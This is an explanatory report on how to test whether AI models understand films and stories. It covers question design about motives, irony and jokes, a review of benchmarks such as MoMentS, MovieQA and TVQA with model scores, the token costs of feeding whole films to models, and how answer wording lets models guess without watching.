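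Other questions require the viewer to connect scenes, such as a woman's offer of $3,000 to whoever kills the shark and the death of her son. If asked whether her contest succeeded, a machine could correctly answer "no", but Benzon hoped it would add that the contest jammed the harbour with boats and led people to kill the wrong shark.

Benzon thought Marcus underestimated how hard it is to get the surface of a story right. Professional critics make mistakes about what happened in a film, and published plot summaries contain errors. In a later comment on a post by Marcus, Benzon said people may not appreciate how hard it is to understand a film until they have done it many times. His own draft has two mistakes. It calls the marine scientist Hooper "Cooper", and one question assumes that Brody, the police chief, is a native of the town, although Benzon's comment on the answer calls him an outsider.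 Testing the questions on people who had just watched the film would probably have caught both.

Benzon used the novel *Wuthering Heights* to show that the order of events can be a test. The book opens near the end of the story, when a new tenant called Lockwood visits the house. A housekeeper later tells him what happened over the previous thirty years, and he returns eight months later and learns how it ended. A reader has to put these events back in order. On his first visit, Lockwood wrongly assumes that the people he meets are an ordinary family. Asking why he thought so tests whether a machine can separate what a character believes from what is true.

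Both works are too famous for a real test, but the method would suit a new film. A panel can include obvious questions, which the game discourages, and questions about feeling and theme, which the template omits. Its weakness is that the test again depends on a curator's selection, since nobody can tell whether the panel's 20 questions represent the hundreds it could have written.

### Checking a set of questions for gaps

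A tester can also compare the questions with a list of what stories contain. *NarraBench* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) provides such a list, drawn from literary theory, with 50 entries in four groups: the content of the story (characters, events, plot), the narration (point of view and style), the discourse (the order and pace at which the narrator reveals events), and the situation in which someone tells the story. Each entry specifies whether the answer to a question about it lies in one passage or depends on the whole text, what form the answer takes, and how much readers may reasonably disagree. For example, a character's name has one right answer, but suspense varies over the course of the story and between readers.

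The researchers found 78 question sets that bore on narrative but could obtain the data for only 39. Ten of these matched all three specifications, 14 missed one, and ten missed two. The researchers set aside the other five, which missed all three. They estimated that the sets covered about 27 per cent of the list. Of the sets they kept, 19 dealt with the content of the story, five with discourse and only two with narration. None tested style, and none tested events in a form the researchers could use. All but two sets assumed a single right answer. Only about 5 per cent used anything other than text, so there is very little material for testing machines on films.

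The 27 per cent is a rough figure, because the list gives every entry equal weight and, as Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has measured how much each one matters to comprehension. A viewer could follow a film without knowing some of the entries, such as the author, the date and the platform of publication. Judged by what people expect each other to learn from a story, a missing question about cause is much more serious than one about the publisher. The survey also left out datasets that were unavailable, in some cases because the stories were in copyright, so it may have missed tests on commercial novels and films.

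The list is still useful for checking questions from any source. A tester could label each question with the entry it belongs to and see which entries have no questions. If none cover what one character knows and another doesn't, the tester can write some. Hamilton and colleagues concede that the labels separate things that interact in a real story. Suspense in a thriller, for instance, depends on both the order of events and whose point of view the reader shares.

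Once a pool of questions is large and has few gaps, the machine needs to answer only a sample of it. If a machine can answer 80 per cent of the pool, its score on 20 questions drawn at random will usually fall within about 18 percentage points of that figure, and its score on 200 within about 6. A simple random draw could still include too few of the rarer kinds of question. If the pool has 900 questions about events and 30 about who knows what, a draw of 200 would include only about six of the second kind. Drawing a fixed number of each kind and reporting the scores separately is safer, because a machine then can't make up for losing track of who knows what by remembering many events.

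## Asking about motives, irony and jokes

Stories rarely state why a character acted or what makes a scene funny, so questions about motives, irony and jokes are harder to write and mark than questions about events. Suppose that in the thriller Paritosh and Marcus imagined, an agent called Anna flies to Moscow to rescue a colleague, Viktor. He has secretly changed sides, and the audience has already seen him report to the enemy. A tester could ask five kinds of question about the film:

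| Kind | What it asks | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | What a character wanted and believed when they acted | Why does Anna fly to Moscow? | She wants to bring Viktor home and believes he is a prisoner there. |
| Dramatic irony | What the audience knows and a character doesn't | Why is it alarming that Anna tells Viktor her escape route? | Viewers know he works for the enemy, but she trusts him. |
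| Verbal irony | What a speaker means by words that literally say something else | Why does Anna call the freezing safe house "the Ritz"? | She is complaining about it. |
| Plot twist | How a disclosure changes the meaning of earlier events | Once viewers learn that the CIA director leaked the secrets, why did he burn the file in the first scene? | He was destroying evidence, though he seemed to be protecting Anna. |
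| When to laugh | Which moments viewers find funny, and why | Where do viewers laugh during the escape? | When a guard holds the door for Anna, because he takes her for his new boss. |

A full answer to a question about motive gives both what the character wants and what she believes. Anna's wish to bring Viktor home explains her flight only if she also believes that he is in Moscow and can't leave. Her belief is partly false, so the question is about the world as she sees it. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In the classic test, Sally leaves a marble in one place, somebody moves it while she is out, and a child has to say where she will look for it.

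Dramatic irony creates the same situation in a story. The tester can ask whose side Viktor is on, and separately whose side Anna thinks he is on. A machine that answers both correctly has distinguished what is true in the story from what Anna believes.

Verbal irony differs from lying because the speaker expects somebody to notice that they don't mean what they say. A twist changes what earlier scenes mean, whereas other surprises, such as an explosion, can leave that meaning intact. To test whether a machine understands a twist, the tester can stop the film before the disclosure, ask why a character burned a file, and ask again at the end. Human viewers will change their answer. A machine that gives the later answer from the start has either made an unusually good inference or already knows the plot.

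### The lost wallet in *Farmer Boy*

Even a children's story leaves most of its characters' motives unstated. In "If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?", a chapter of *Rebooting AI* (2019), Marcus and Davis analyse a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's novel *Farmer Boy*. Almanzo, who is nine, finds a wallet full of money in the street. His father guesses that it belongs to a Mr Thompson. Almanzo finds Thompson in a shop and asks, "Did you lose a pocketbook?" Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with fifteen hundred dollars in it. "Is this it?" Almanzo asks. Thompson snatches the wallet, counts the money twice, sighs with relief and remarks that "this durn boy didn't steal any of it".

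Marcus and Davis ask why Thompson slapped his pocket. Wilder mentions only the slap and the shout, so the reader has to supply the steps between them:

1. Before Almanzo speaks, Thompson assumes that the wallet is in his pocket.
2. The question makes him realise that he may have lost it.
3. He slaps the pocket to find out.
4. He doesn't feel the wallet, so he concludes that it is gone.

Each step depends on ordinary knowledge. People can drop things without noticing, often keep wallets in their pockets, and can feel a wallet through cloth. They also hurry to check something important to them when they doubt it.

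The chapter's other questions are just as easy for people. One is whether Thompson knew about the loss before Almanzo spoke, and another is who almost lost $1,500. To explain "Is this it?", a reader has to see that "this" is the wallet in Almanzo's hand and "it" is the one Thompson lost, and that they are the same wallet. The last question is whether all the money was still there. Wilder never gives the total that Thompson counted, but his relief and his remark about stealing show that none was missing. Marcus and Davis don't ask why he counted twice, but the remark shows that he suspected the boy who was returning his money, and most readers will think him ungrateful.

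Marcus and Davis then change the facts. If Almanzo had found his grandmother's wallet, Thompson would have no reason to panic. If a mugger had taken Thompson's wallet at knifepoint, Thompson would already know it was gone. A tester can use such changes to check whether an answer depends on the story. A machine that gives the same explanation for the slap in every version is probably relying on what people usually do.

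In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave the passage to a leading reading model on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's website. It correctly answered questions about how much money there was and who owned the wallet. But when they asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it wrongly named Thompson as the person who found it. Models have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

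### Writing plausible wrong answers

Many tests use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. The difficulty is that a motive question with careless wrong answers tests very little. If the alternatives are that a bee stung Thompson or that he was dancing, anyone can choose correctly without reading the story. Better wrong answers keep the action and change the belief or the wish behind it. For example, the choices for why Thompson slapped his pocket could be:

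- to find out whether his wallet was still there
- to show Almanzo that his wallet was still there
- to stop Almanzo from taking his wallet
- to take out his wallet and count his money

The first answer is right. The second would make sense if Thompson still believed he had the wallet, but he shouts that he has lost it. The third uses his suspicion of the boy, which he reveals only later, and the fourth puts the counting at the wrong point in the scene. All four are about the same length and mention the wallet, so their length and wording don't show which one is right.

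*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,335 questions about 168 short films from the collection that Ghermi and colleagues assembled. Sixteen annotators watched the films in full and alternated weekly between writing questions and writing wrong answers for each other's questions. Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues checked the wrong answers as the annotators wrote them. One question is why an old man gives a bearded man a beer and leaves the cabin. The answer is that he wants the man to follow him outside so they can talk.

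When an annotator submitted a set of three wrong answers, software gave a language model the question and the four options six times, without the film and with the options in a different order each time. If the model chose correctly at least five times, the software flagged the set. A model guessing at random would trigger the flag about once in 200 sets. But a set whose wording let the model guess correctly half the time would still pass about 89 per cent of the time.

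The check removed some clues but not all of them. Four small models were given the questions and answer options but nothing from the film. They scored between 55 and 61 per cent on an early pilot and between 35 and 40 per cent on the final questions, where chance is 25 per cent. One of them, LLaVA-Video-7B, scored 40 per cent on the final questions without any film and 49 per cent with frames and a transcript. Its score with the film was 24 points above chance, but the film had added only nine of those points.

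### How well models follow characters' minds

Three people watched the *MoMentS* films up to the moment in question and answered a random sample of 100 questions. They averaged 86 per cent, and their majority answer was right 91 per cent of the time. The best model that Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 66 per cent on the full set of questions when given 64 frames and a transcript of the film up to that point. It scored 68 per cent when given only the relevant scene, which lasted 42 seconds on average.

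The commercial models tested later did only slightly better or worse. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, reported 71 per cent for GPT-4o, 65 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 63 for GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting on high. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score by 2.6 points. The researchers then tried a prompt that made models describe what was visible, work out the situation and only then apply social conventions. This raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's score by 6.5 points and GPT-4o's by 1.6, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and the models still trailed people by about 14 points. Stronger models now exist and could score higher.

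The *MoMentS* results suggest that part of the problem is perception. Two large models gained six and nine points when they received pictures as well as a scene's transcript, so most of their score came from the dialogue. Smaller models did worst on questions about what characters believe and what they can see or hear. The pictures helped least on questions about sarcasm and other indirect speech, probably because the dialogue already contains most of the evidence.

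Some ironic remarks, however, can't be understood without the picture. Park and colleagues also used VAGUE, a set of about 1,600 ambiguous remarks paired with images. In one, a man is drinking while another person talks to him, and somebody asks whether he is "planning to set a world record for longest time without speaking". The model has to choose the intended meaning from four options. Here, the right answer is that he should join the conversation. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose correctly 73 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 59 per cent of the time. The three-stage prompt raised these scores to 77 and 62 per cent.

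Feature films are a harder test of motives because the evidence is further apart. For *LF-VideoQA*, Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,327 questions about characters' beliefs in 94 films released since 2023. The scenes needed to answer a question span 23 minutes on average. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade has changed by a late scene in *Deadpool & Wolverine*. Wade promises Logan that an agency can repair his ruined world but later admits that he isn't sure, and Logan finally sees the agency refuse.

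Models wrote the questions from the screenplays, along with lists of claims that a complete answer should make. Another model then checked which of those claims each answer contained. The same model, Qwen3.6, did very differently depending on what it received:

| What Qwen3.6 received | Required claims in its answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Screenplay | 47 |
| Film frames and subtitles, without sound | 28 |
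| Subtitles only | 15 |
| Text descriptions of the pictures only | 1 |

The last row also suggests that memory of these films contributed little, even though the model was trained after many of them came out. The gap between the first two rows is mostly due to perception. A screenplay describes the important actions, whereas the model received one frame every five seconds and had to recognise what was in it. Some meaning could also have been lost because the model had no sound.

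Inference is probably a problem too, because the model left out more than half of the required claims even when it had the screenplay. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines completeness and accuracy, it scored 0.61 with the screenplay on questions about a character's false belief, which test dramatic irony. It scored only 0.20 on questions about what one character thinks another believes, and 0.39 on questions about when a character's understanding changes.

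These scores may make the models look worse than they are. Two people checked 150 of the questions, and both judged only 80 per cent of the claims to be supported by the screenplay. A model may also omit a claim because it wrote a short answer. Without scores from people who watched the same films, it is hard to know how many of the claims an attentive viewer would mention. Shaar and colleagues also tested only open-weight models.

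Another large set, MovieGraph-ToM, has 65,600 questions about social reasoning in 30 feature films, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026). But as Shaar and colleagues point out, models tested on it receive selected frames and pieces of script, so they don't have to find the relevant scenes.

### Scoring when to laugh

The 2024 bet requires a machine to "know when to laugh", but viewers don't all laugh at the same moments. A tester can measure how much they agree and hold the machine to the same standard. Suppose a microphone records when each of 30 people laughs during a new 100-minute comedy. Each person watches alone, because laughter spreads in a cinema. The tester divides the film into 600 ten-second windows and finds 40 in which at least half the viewers laughed. The machine then lists the windows in which it expects laughter.

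If the score counted only the laughs found, a machine could get full marks by marking every window. A fairer score is twice the number of correct windows, divided by the number the machine marked plus the 40 real ones. If the machine marks 64 windows and 34 of them are correct, it scores 68/104, or 65 per cent. Marking 64 windows at random would score about 8 per cent. For a human baseline, the tester can score each viewer the same way against the other 29. A viewer who laughs in 28 of the 40 windows and in eight others scores 56/76, or 74 per cent. The machine found more of the jokes than this viewer did, but it scored lower because it also marked 30 windows where few people laughed.

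When a moment divides the audience, for example when a third of the viewers laugh, neither laughing nor staying silent is a mistake, so the tester could leave those windows out. The tester should also split the viewers into two groups of 15 and compare the windows each group picks. If the groups differ widely, the film is a poor choice for this part of the test.

A machine can still mark the right moments by using cues other than the jokes themselves. Laugh tracks and subtitles that label laughter reveal where the jokes are. Comic music and an actor's pause are subtler cues, which human viewers also use. The tester should remove the laugh track and the labels, and ask the machine to explain the joke at each moment it marks.

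### Explaining the joke

*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists four recurring ways in which pictures and captions create humour and other indirect meanings: a mismatch between what the audience expects and what it gets, analogy, exaggeration, and a story that builds to a payoff. A cartoon by Bob Mankoff, the *New Yorker*'s former cartoon editor, uses the first. In it, a man on the phone checks his diary and says, "How about never? Is never good for you?" The mismatch is between his polite tone and his rude message.

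A person can understand a joke without finding it funny, but early tests did not separate the two. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, by Jack Hessel and colleagues (2023), used captions from a *New Yorker* contest to test whether models could match a caption to its cartoon, choose the funnier of two captions, and explain the joke. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, point out that choosing the funnier caption depends partly on the taste of a particular audience.

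One cartoon, captioned "Can you please pass the cow?", shows people in a boardroom with enormous cups of coffee. In the Aventine podcast *Can AI Make You Laugh?*, the host, Marcus, and Yejin Choi, one of Hessel's co-authors, compared a person's explanation of the joke with GPT-3's. The person said that cups this large need a whole cow instead of a small jug of cream. GPT-3's explanation mentioned the large cups and the cow, but added that the cow was "probably not lactose free". Choi said that people preferred the human explanations the vast majority of the time.

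Liang and colleagues later ran newer models on several humour tests and compared them with published human scores:

| Task | Best model (per cent correct) | People (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the caption for a *New Yorker* cartoon | 82.3 | 94.0 |
| Choose the moral of a comic built on a contradiction | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| Choose the title of such a comic | 83.3 | 97.5 |
| Fill in the missing words about a meme | 60.4 | 81.9 |

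No model matched people on any of these tasks, though the best came within seven points on morals. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the best caption score, and open-weight models had the best scores on the other tasks, so the gap for the strongest models of late 2026 may be smaller. Reasoning at length didn't reliably help here either. One model's reasoning version was much better at detecting dark humour, but worse at choosing captions and morals.

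Part of the difficulty with visual jokes is perceiving what happens on screen. *v-HUB* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,218 clips whose humour doesn't depend on speech. They average 14 seconds, and 267 come from Charlie Chaplin's films. Models had to choose the right caption for a clip from five. GPT-4o chose correctly 76 per cent of the time from a detailed written description, but 65 per cent from the silent video. Adding sound raised one small model's score from 55 to 62 per cent but didn't improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The scores may overstate the models' understanding, because the right caption was always playful and the four wrong ones were plain descriptions of other clips, so a model could sometimes choose correctly without watching.

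Explaining the clips was harder than choosing captions. Shi and colleagues compared the events in each explanation with those in human-written ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.37 when given written descriptions of the clips and 0.21 when given the video. The first score is low even though the model didn't have to interpret any video, which suggests that it often missed the point of the joke or chose different details to explain.

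Missing cultural knowledge also contributed, but less. When Shi and colleagues supplied written background knowledge for 374 clips that rely on it, the caption score of Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model, rose from 62 to 66 per cent. The models also did worse on Chaplin clips than on recent online ones, but this could be due to the style of the comedy rather than its age.

Narad and colleagues gave models a written description of each cartoon with its caption, so the models did not need to see the drawing. They asked the models to explain about 300 jokes and checked each explanation for one to three essential points. For a politician who tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote," a model had to mention both senses of "weasel", the animal and the insult. The best model, o3, included 87.5 per cent of the points, but there was no human score to compare this with, and the model that marked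 the answers was slightly lenient. Models whose reasoning training covered only mathematics, science and programming did better than versions without that training. This suggests that getting a joke depends partly on general inference, which has improved rapidly.

o3 scored 60 per cent on the 100 points that Narad and colleagues selected because models missed them most often. This selection almost guaranteed a low score, but the points do show what kind of joke remained difficult. Cultural references were no more common among them than in the full set. In one cartoon, an upset elf at a laptop says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." The joke is that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance to an employee. None of the models got it. They would certainly have known about Santa and about office harassment, but they failed to connect the two.

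The jokes in these cartoons and short clips are mostly self-contained. In a feature-length comedy, viewers may laugh at a line because it repeats one from the first act that wasn't funny at the time. To get that joke, a machine has to remember the earlier scene.

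## Showing the machine a whole film

A machine can get a joke that repeats a line from the first act only if it still has access to that act. Software samples still frames from the film at regular intervals and converts the frames and soundtrack into tokens. A multimodal model takes in these tokens in order, along with timestamps, and the whole sequence has to fit in its context window.

### What a two-hour film costs

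Google's Gemini models accept video files directly, and by default the software takes one frame a second, so a two-hour film becomes 7,200 frames. Google's *Media resolution*, a page for developers, lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution for the Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models. Sound adds 25 tokens a second at either setting.

| Setting | 7,200 frames (tokens) | Sound (tokens) | Total (tokens) |
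|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 504,000 | 180,000 | 684,000 |
| High resolution | 2,016,000 | 180,000 | 2,196,000 |

The Gemini 4 models have a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, according to the website AI Toolbox. At the default setting, the film fills about 65 per cent of the window, which leaves room for questions and reasoning. At high resolution, it would need more than twice as many tokens as the window holds. Google uses slightly different rates in its video guide but gives similar limits of about three hours at the default setting and one hour at high resolution.

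Cinema films usually run at 24 frames a second, so a model that sees one frame a second skips 23 of every 24 and can miss a glance between two characters. Google warns that this default rate may lose detail in fast action and quick scene changes. Doubling the rate would bring the two-hour film to 1,188,000 tokens, which would no longer fit in the context window.

Frames at 70 tokens are also coarse, and Google recommends high resolution for reading dense text or small details. If the plot of a thriller depends on an address on an envelope, the tester could send the ten minutes around that scene at high resolution. This would add only 126,000 tokens, but it would also tell the machine where to look. It is fairer to use one setting for the whole film and note which questions depend on small text.

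Some leading models can't take video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only text and images as inputs, with a maximum of 922,000 tokens. A tester would have to cut the film into stills and supply the dialogue as text. All 7,200 stills would fit only if each took up no more than 128 tokens. The model would also get no music, tone of voice or off-screen noise. Two models tested on the same film may therefore have received very different inputs, so a tester should publish exactly what each one got.

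Dialogue takes far fewer tokens than video. In the 94 recent films that Shaar and colleagues used for their questions about characters' beliefs, the subtitles averaged 14,000 tokens per film, about 2 per cent of the number needed for the default video.

The number of tokens also grows with the number of questions. Asking 200 questions separately, so that one can't help with another, means sending the film 200 times, or about 137 million tokens. Keeping the film in one long conversation takes less processing, but the earlier questions then stay in the context window.

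### Ways to shorten a film

Testers often give a model less than the full stream, and Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, compared several ways of doing so on the same 628 questions. The questions cover 61 complete Hollywood films and have four answer options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scored as follows:

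| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Per cent correct |
|---|---|
| The question and its options only | 26.6 |
| An agent's search through notes on one-minute clips | 30.3 |
| 256 silent frames | 39.3 |
| Notes on silent frames | 46.0 |
| Subtitles | 48.1 |
| All the notes on one-minute clips with sound | 58.9 |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1 |

The simplest method is to send fewer frames. Over a 90-minute film, 256 frames means one every 21 seconds. Bamman and colleagues ran six models at several frame counts, and going from 64 frames to 256 raised scores by no more than 3.6 points. Gemini 3 Flash scored 22 points higher with the whole film than with 256 silent frames. The whole film included sound and far more frames, so sound may not explain all of the gain, but most of it probably came from hearing the dialogue.

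Another method is to have a model write notes on the film. Bamman and colleagues split each film into clips of about a minute, always at a camera cut, and had Gemini 3 Flash describe each clip. A model then read all the notes in order and answered the questions. When Gemini 3 Flash answered them too, its score was within the margin of error of its score on the whole film. Notes also make it possible to test models that can't take video. From the same notes, GPT-5-mini scored 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46.

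Notes on a film can include what the model that wrote them already knew about it. Claude Haiku 4.5, answering from Gemini 3 Flash's notes, did better on films that Gemini could already answer questions about without watching. Bamman and colleagues took this as a sign that Gemini's prior knowledge had entered the notes. A test that uses notes therefore measures both models, and both need a closed-book run.

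Notes don't always work as well as this. Shaar and colleagues had models write notes on silent ten-second chunks and then combined the notes with subtitles. On their 0-to-1 scale, Qwen3.6 scored 0.24 with notes and subtitles and 0.30 with frames and subtitles. Qwen3.8 scored 0.11 with notes and subtitles but 0.18 with subtitles alone, so the extra text seems to have interfered.

An agent, a model that chooses which parts of the film to load, uses even fewer tokens. Google's version reads the question, then requests pieces of the transcript, sound or pictures until it has enough to answer. Google's announcement, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026), reported up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and up to 7 per cent better accuracy than with one frame a second. The trade publication PPC Land pointed out that the two figures come from different tests, and that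 the test with the largest reduction in tokens had the smallest gain in accuracy.

Independent results on films are much less encouraging. Gemini 3 Flash scored half as high when it searched the clip notes as when it read them all. An agent that fetched frames resembling the question's wording barely beat guessing, whichever model it used, because searching images can't find a line of dialogue. In Shaar and colleagues' test, Qwen3.6 scored 0.20 as an agent and 0.30 when it received frames and subtitles directly. These agents used simpler tools than Google's, so a current Gemini model might do better.

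Models can do better when people find the relevant scene for them. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge claims about films as true or false. For claims that depended on a single scene, they replaced frames from the whole film with frames from that scene, which people had marked by hand. With subtitles in both cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 59 to 74 per cent.

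An agent reads the question before it looks at the film, which is a problem for a test of comprehension. A person in a cinema doesn't know what they will be asked. The agent can go and look when asked what was written on an envelope, but to explain why a line in the last act is funny, it has to search for an earlier line that it doesn't know exists. For a fair comparison with human memory, a tester could make the machine go through the film first, write its own notes, and answer only from those notes.

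### Question sets from summaries and clips

Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues (2015) built the first large question set about films, *MovieQA*, which has 14,944 questions about 408 films, each with five possible answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the questions from Wikipedia plot summaries, without having to watch the films, and a program later matched film clips to lines of the summaries. *Progressive Attention Memory Network for Movie Story Question Answering* (2019) notes that only 140 of the films came with clips, which left 6,462 questions for systems that were supposed to use the pictures. The other versions of the task supplied text, such as subtitles, scripts or the summaries themselves. *DeepStory* (2017) argued that systems could answer most of the questions from text, and that the descriptions often contained information missing from the clips.

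*TVQA* (Lei, Yu and colleagues, 2018) fixed the first of these problems. Its 152,545 questions cover 21,793 clips from six American series, including *Friends* and *House*. Workers wrote the questions after watching each clip and reading its subtitles. Lei and colleagues designed them so that a system would have to find the right moment, follow the dialogue and recognise something on screen. But each clip lasts only 60 or 90 seconds, too short to test whether a machine remembers anything from an earlier act.

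### Answering without the film

Jasani, Girdhar and Ramanan (2019), in *Are we asking the right questions in MovieQA?*, built a system that didn't use the film and still beat nearly every system that did. They used the plot summaries of the films in MovieQA to compute word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words close together if they tend to appear near each other in text. "Quidditch", for example, ended up near "Harry". The system averaged the vectors of the words in the question, did the same for each of the five answers, and picked the answer whose average was closest to the question's.

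The program got 49.9 per cent of the validation questions right, where guessing would score 20. On the official ranking for systems using clips and subtitles, it scored 47.0 per cent, ahead of 45.3 for the next entry. It came first in every category but one of the five, the one that supplied the plot summaries, where the best system already scored about 85 per cent. Jasani and colleagues also gave their word vectors to a published system that could use the film. That system scored 50.0 per cent from the questions and answers alone and 48.9 per cent with video and subtitles.

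They traced the problem to how the workers wrote the answers. Names and words from the relevant part of the summary often appeared in the right answer but not in the wrong ones, so the program could match them to the question.

However, the score fell to 19.3 per cent, no better than guessing, when Jasani and colleagues left the validation films' plots out of the vectors. With vectors computed from news articles, it was 20.3 per cent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) objected in *What Gives the Answer Away?* that the program was not working from the questions alone, because it had learnt from summaries of the films in the test. In today's terms, the experiment is closer to a closed-book test of a model trained on the plots.

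Yang and colleagues ran a cleaner version. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the questions and answers in each set's training portion, and tested it on other questions from the same set:

| What RoBERTa received | MovieQA (per cent correct) | TVQA (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer options only | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| The question and its options | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Guessing | 20.0 | 20.0 |

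The model did almost as well without the question as with it, so it had mostly learnt what right answers look like. The best system with access to clips and subtitles scored 72.4 per cent on TVQA, so the clips mattered, but nearly half the questions could be answered without them.

Some of these clues were specific to individual writers. Yang and colleagues trained and tested the model on questions by one TVQA writer at a time. It chose the correct answer for 90 per cent of one writer's questions and 25 per cent of another's. When they tested it on each of the ten writers after training it on the other nine, its accuracy fell by 2 to 21 points for all but one writer. They recommended that training and test questions come from different writers.

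On MovieQA, "why" and "how" questions were more than 10 points easier to guess than "who", "what" and "where" questions. On TVQA, "why" questions were the easiest to guess. The right answer to a question about motive tends to be longer and more specific than the wrong ones, which helps a model pick it out. The questions that best test comprehension therefore tend to be the easiest to guess.

Newer sets have the same weakness. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave leading models the questions and answer options from several video tests, but not the videos. The models could still answer 40 to 60 per cent of the questions, far above chance.

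TVQA also relied heavily on dialogue. In the original results, cited in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024), people who read the subtitles scored 11 points higher than people who saw only the video. The 2024 paper also tested models on mismatched inputs, such as the right pictures with the wrong subtitles, and sorted questions by which input mattered more. Wrong subtitles hurt performance on the subtitle questions more than wrong pictures hurt performance on the video questions, which suggests that the models had learnt to rely mainly on the text.

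### Using question-only and subtitle-only runs

A question-only run gives the machine only the question and its answer options, without even the film's title. It shows whether the wording gives the answer away. A subtitle-only run adds the dialogue as text, but no pictures or sound. It shows whether the machine needed the rest of the film.

A question-only run can also measure memory, because a model may recognise a famous film from its characters' names. Designers can avoid this by replacing each name in that run with a neutral description, such as "the pilot".

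A model that guesses at random on 300 questions with four options each will get about 75 right. If the designer threw those out, they would lose a quarter of a good test. *MoMentS* repeated the check with the options in a new order each time, which flags far fewer good questions by chance.

Writers can usually keep a flagged question if they improve its wrong answers. Yang and colleagues suggested running a language model while the writers work, so that each writer sees immediately when the model guesses correctly. They also suggested tracking the results by writer, since one careless person can spoil a large part of a question set. Questions without answer options need this check too, because their wording can reveal parts of the story.

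Test designers would do better to keep the questions that can be answered from subtitles alone and report them separately from those that need the picture. Films tell much of their story through dialogue, and a person listening from the next room could follow a good part of most films. Deleting every question that can be answered from the subtitles would leave only a test of vision. In the spy thriller, the dialogue reveals whom Anna tells about her escape route, but only the picture shows who is standing in the doorway as she says it. If a machine scores 85 per cent on the first kind of question and 40 on the second, an average of 62.5 hides how poorly it does when it needs the picture.

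Bamman and colleagues used an automatic transcript of the soundtrack as subtitles, whereas subtitles for deaf viewers often name the speaker and describe noises. Scores obtained with the two kinds of subtitles aren't comparable.

A model that fails a question when given only the subtitles may just be weak, and the subtitles may still be enough to answer it. Testing people can settle this. *Read, Look or Listen?* (2023) gave annotators 650 TVQA questions about *Friends*, each with only the subtitles, the pictures or the speech. Five annotators tried each question with each input. This is too expensive for a large set, but a designer could do it for a sample of 50 questions and see how often the results for people and the model differ on which inputs a question requires.

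### Sets that use complete films

Since 2024, researchers have mostly built larger sets by having models write the questions. *CinePile* (2024) has about 300,000 training and 5,000 test questions about film scenes, mostly multiple choice. Its makers conceded that a motivated person with enough time could write harder questions than their language model did. The set by Ghermi and colleagues has only about ten questions per film, but it uses complete short films, so a question can depend on both the beginning and the end.

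*ALLVB* (2025) moved to full-length films and is far larger. GPT-4o divided the scripts of 1,376 films into sub-plots and filled in 91 question templates, producing 252,420 multiple-choice questions, about 183 per film. *MovieCORE* (2025) sought deeper questions by having several AI agents review each other's work. One agent, the Skeptical Researcher, challenged the assumptions behind each question and answer, and another, the Detective, proposed further questions about causes, motives and biases.

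Zaranis and colleagues argue that writing questions automatically gives every part of a film equal weight, so many questions concern details that no viewer would remember. They criticise question sets such as *InfiniBench* (2024), which covers long films and television programmes, for this. A template can generate a question about the colour of a car in every scene, but a viewer who forgets the colour may still have understood the film.

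For their own set, Movie Facts and Fibs, 26 human annotators watched 53 complete films averaging 88 minutes and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differ as little as possible. They aimed to write about events that a viewer would remember without rewatching. Other annotators then watched the films and judged the claims, and the researchers removed 104 faulty pairs, leaving 868. A model sees one claim at a time and earns a point only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25 per cent on average.

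Bamman and colleagues wanted popular films that anyone could share legally, so they extracted 1.4 million weekly box-office figures from old issues of *Variety* and looked for films among their year's top 100 whose owners had not renewed the copyright. They excluded films based on a story that was still in copyright, such as *It's a Wonderful Life*. Seven of the researchers then watched the remaining 61 sound films in full and wrote 779 questions. Some are about plot and motive, and others are about how the film tells its story. For example, one asks who first sees a doctor enter a room, and the answer is the audience.

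The films are at least 60 years old, and models know a good deal about them. Given just the title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each answered about 40 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers dropped 151 questions to bring this down to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The cuts fell most heavily on questions about symbolism and how the films portray social groups, which critics often discuss, and least on questions about specific images. The remaining questions therefore focus more on what is on screen than the original set did.

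### Current scores and what is missing

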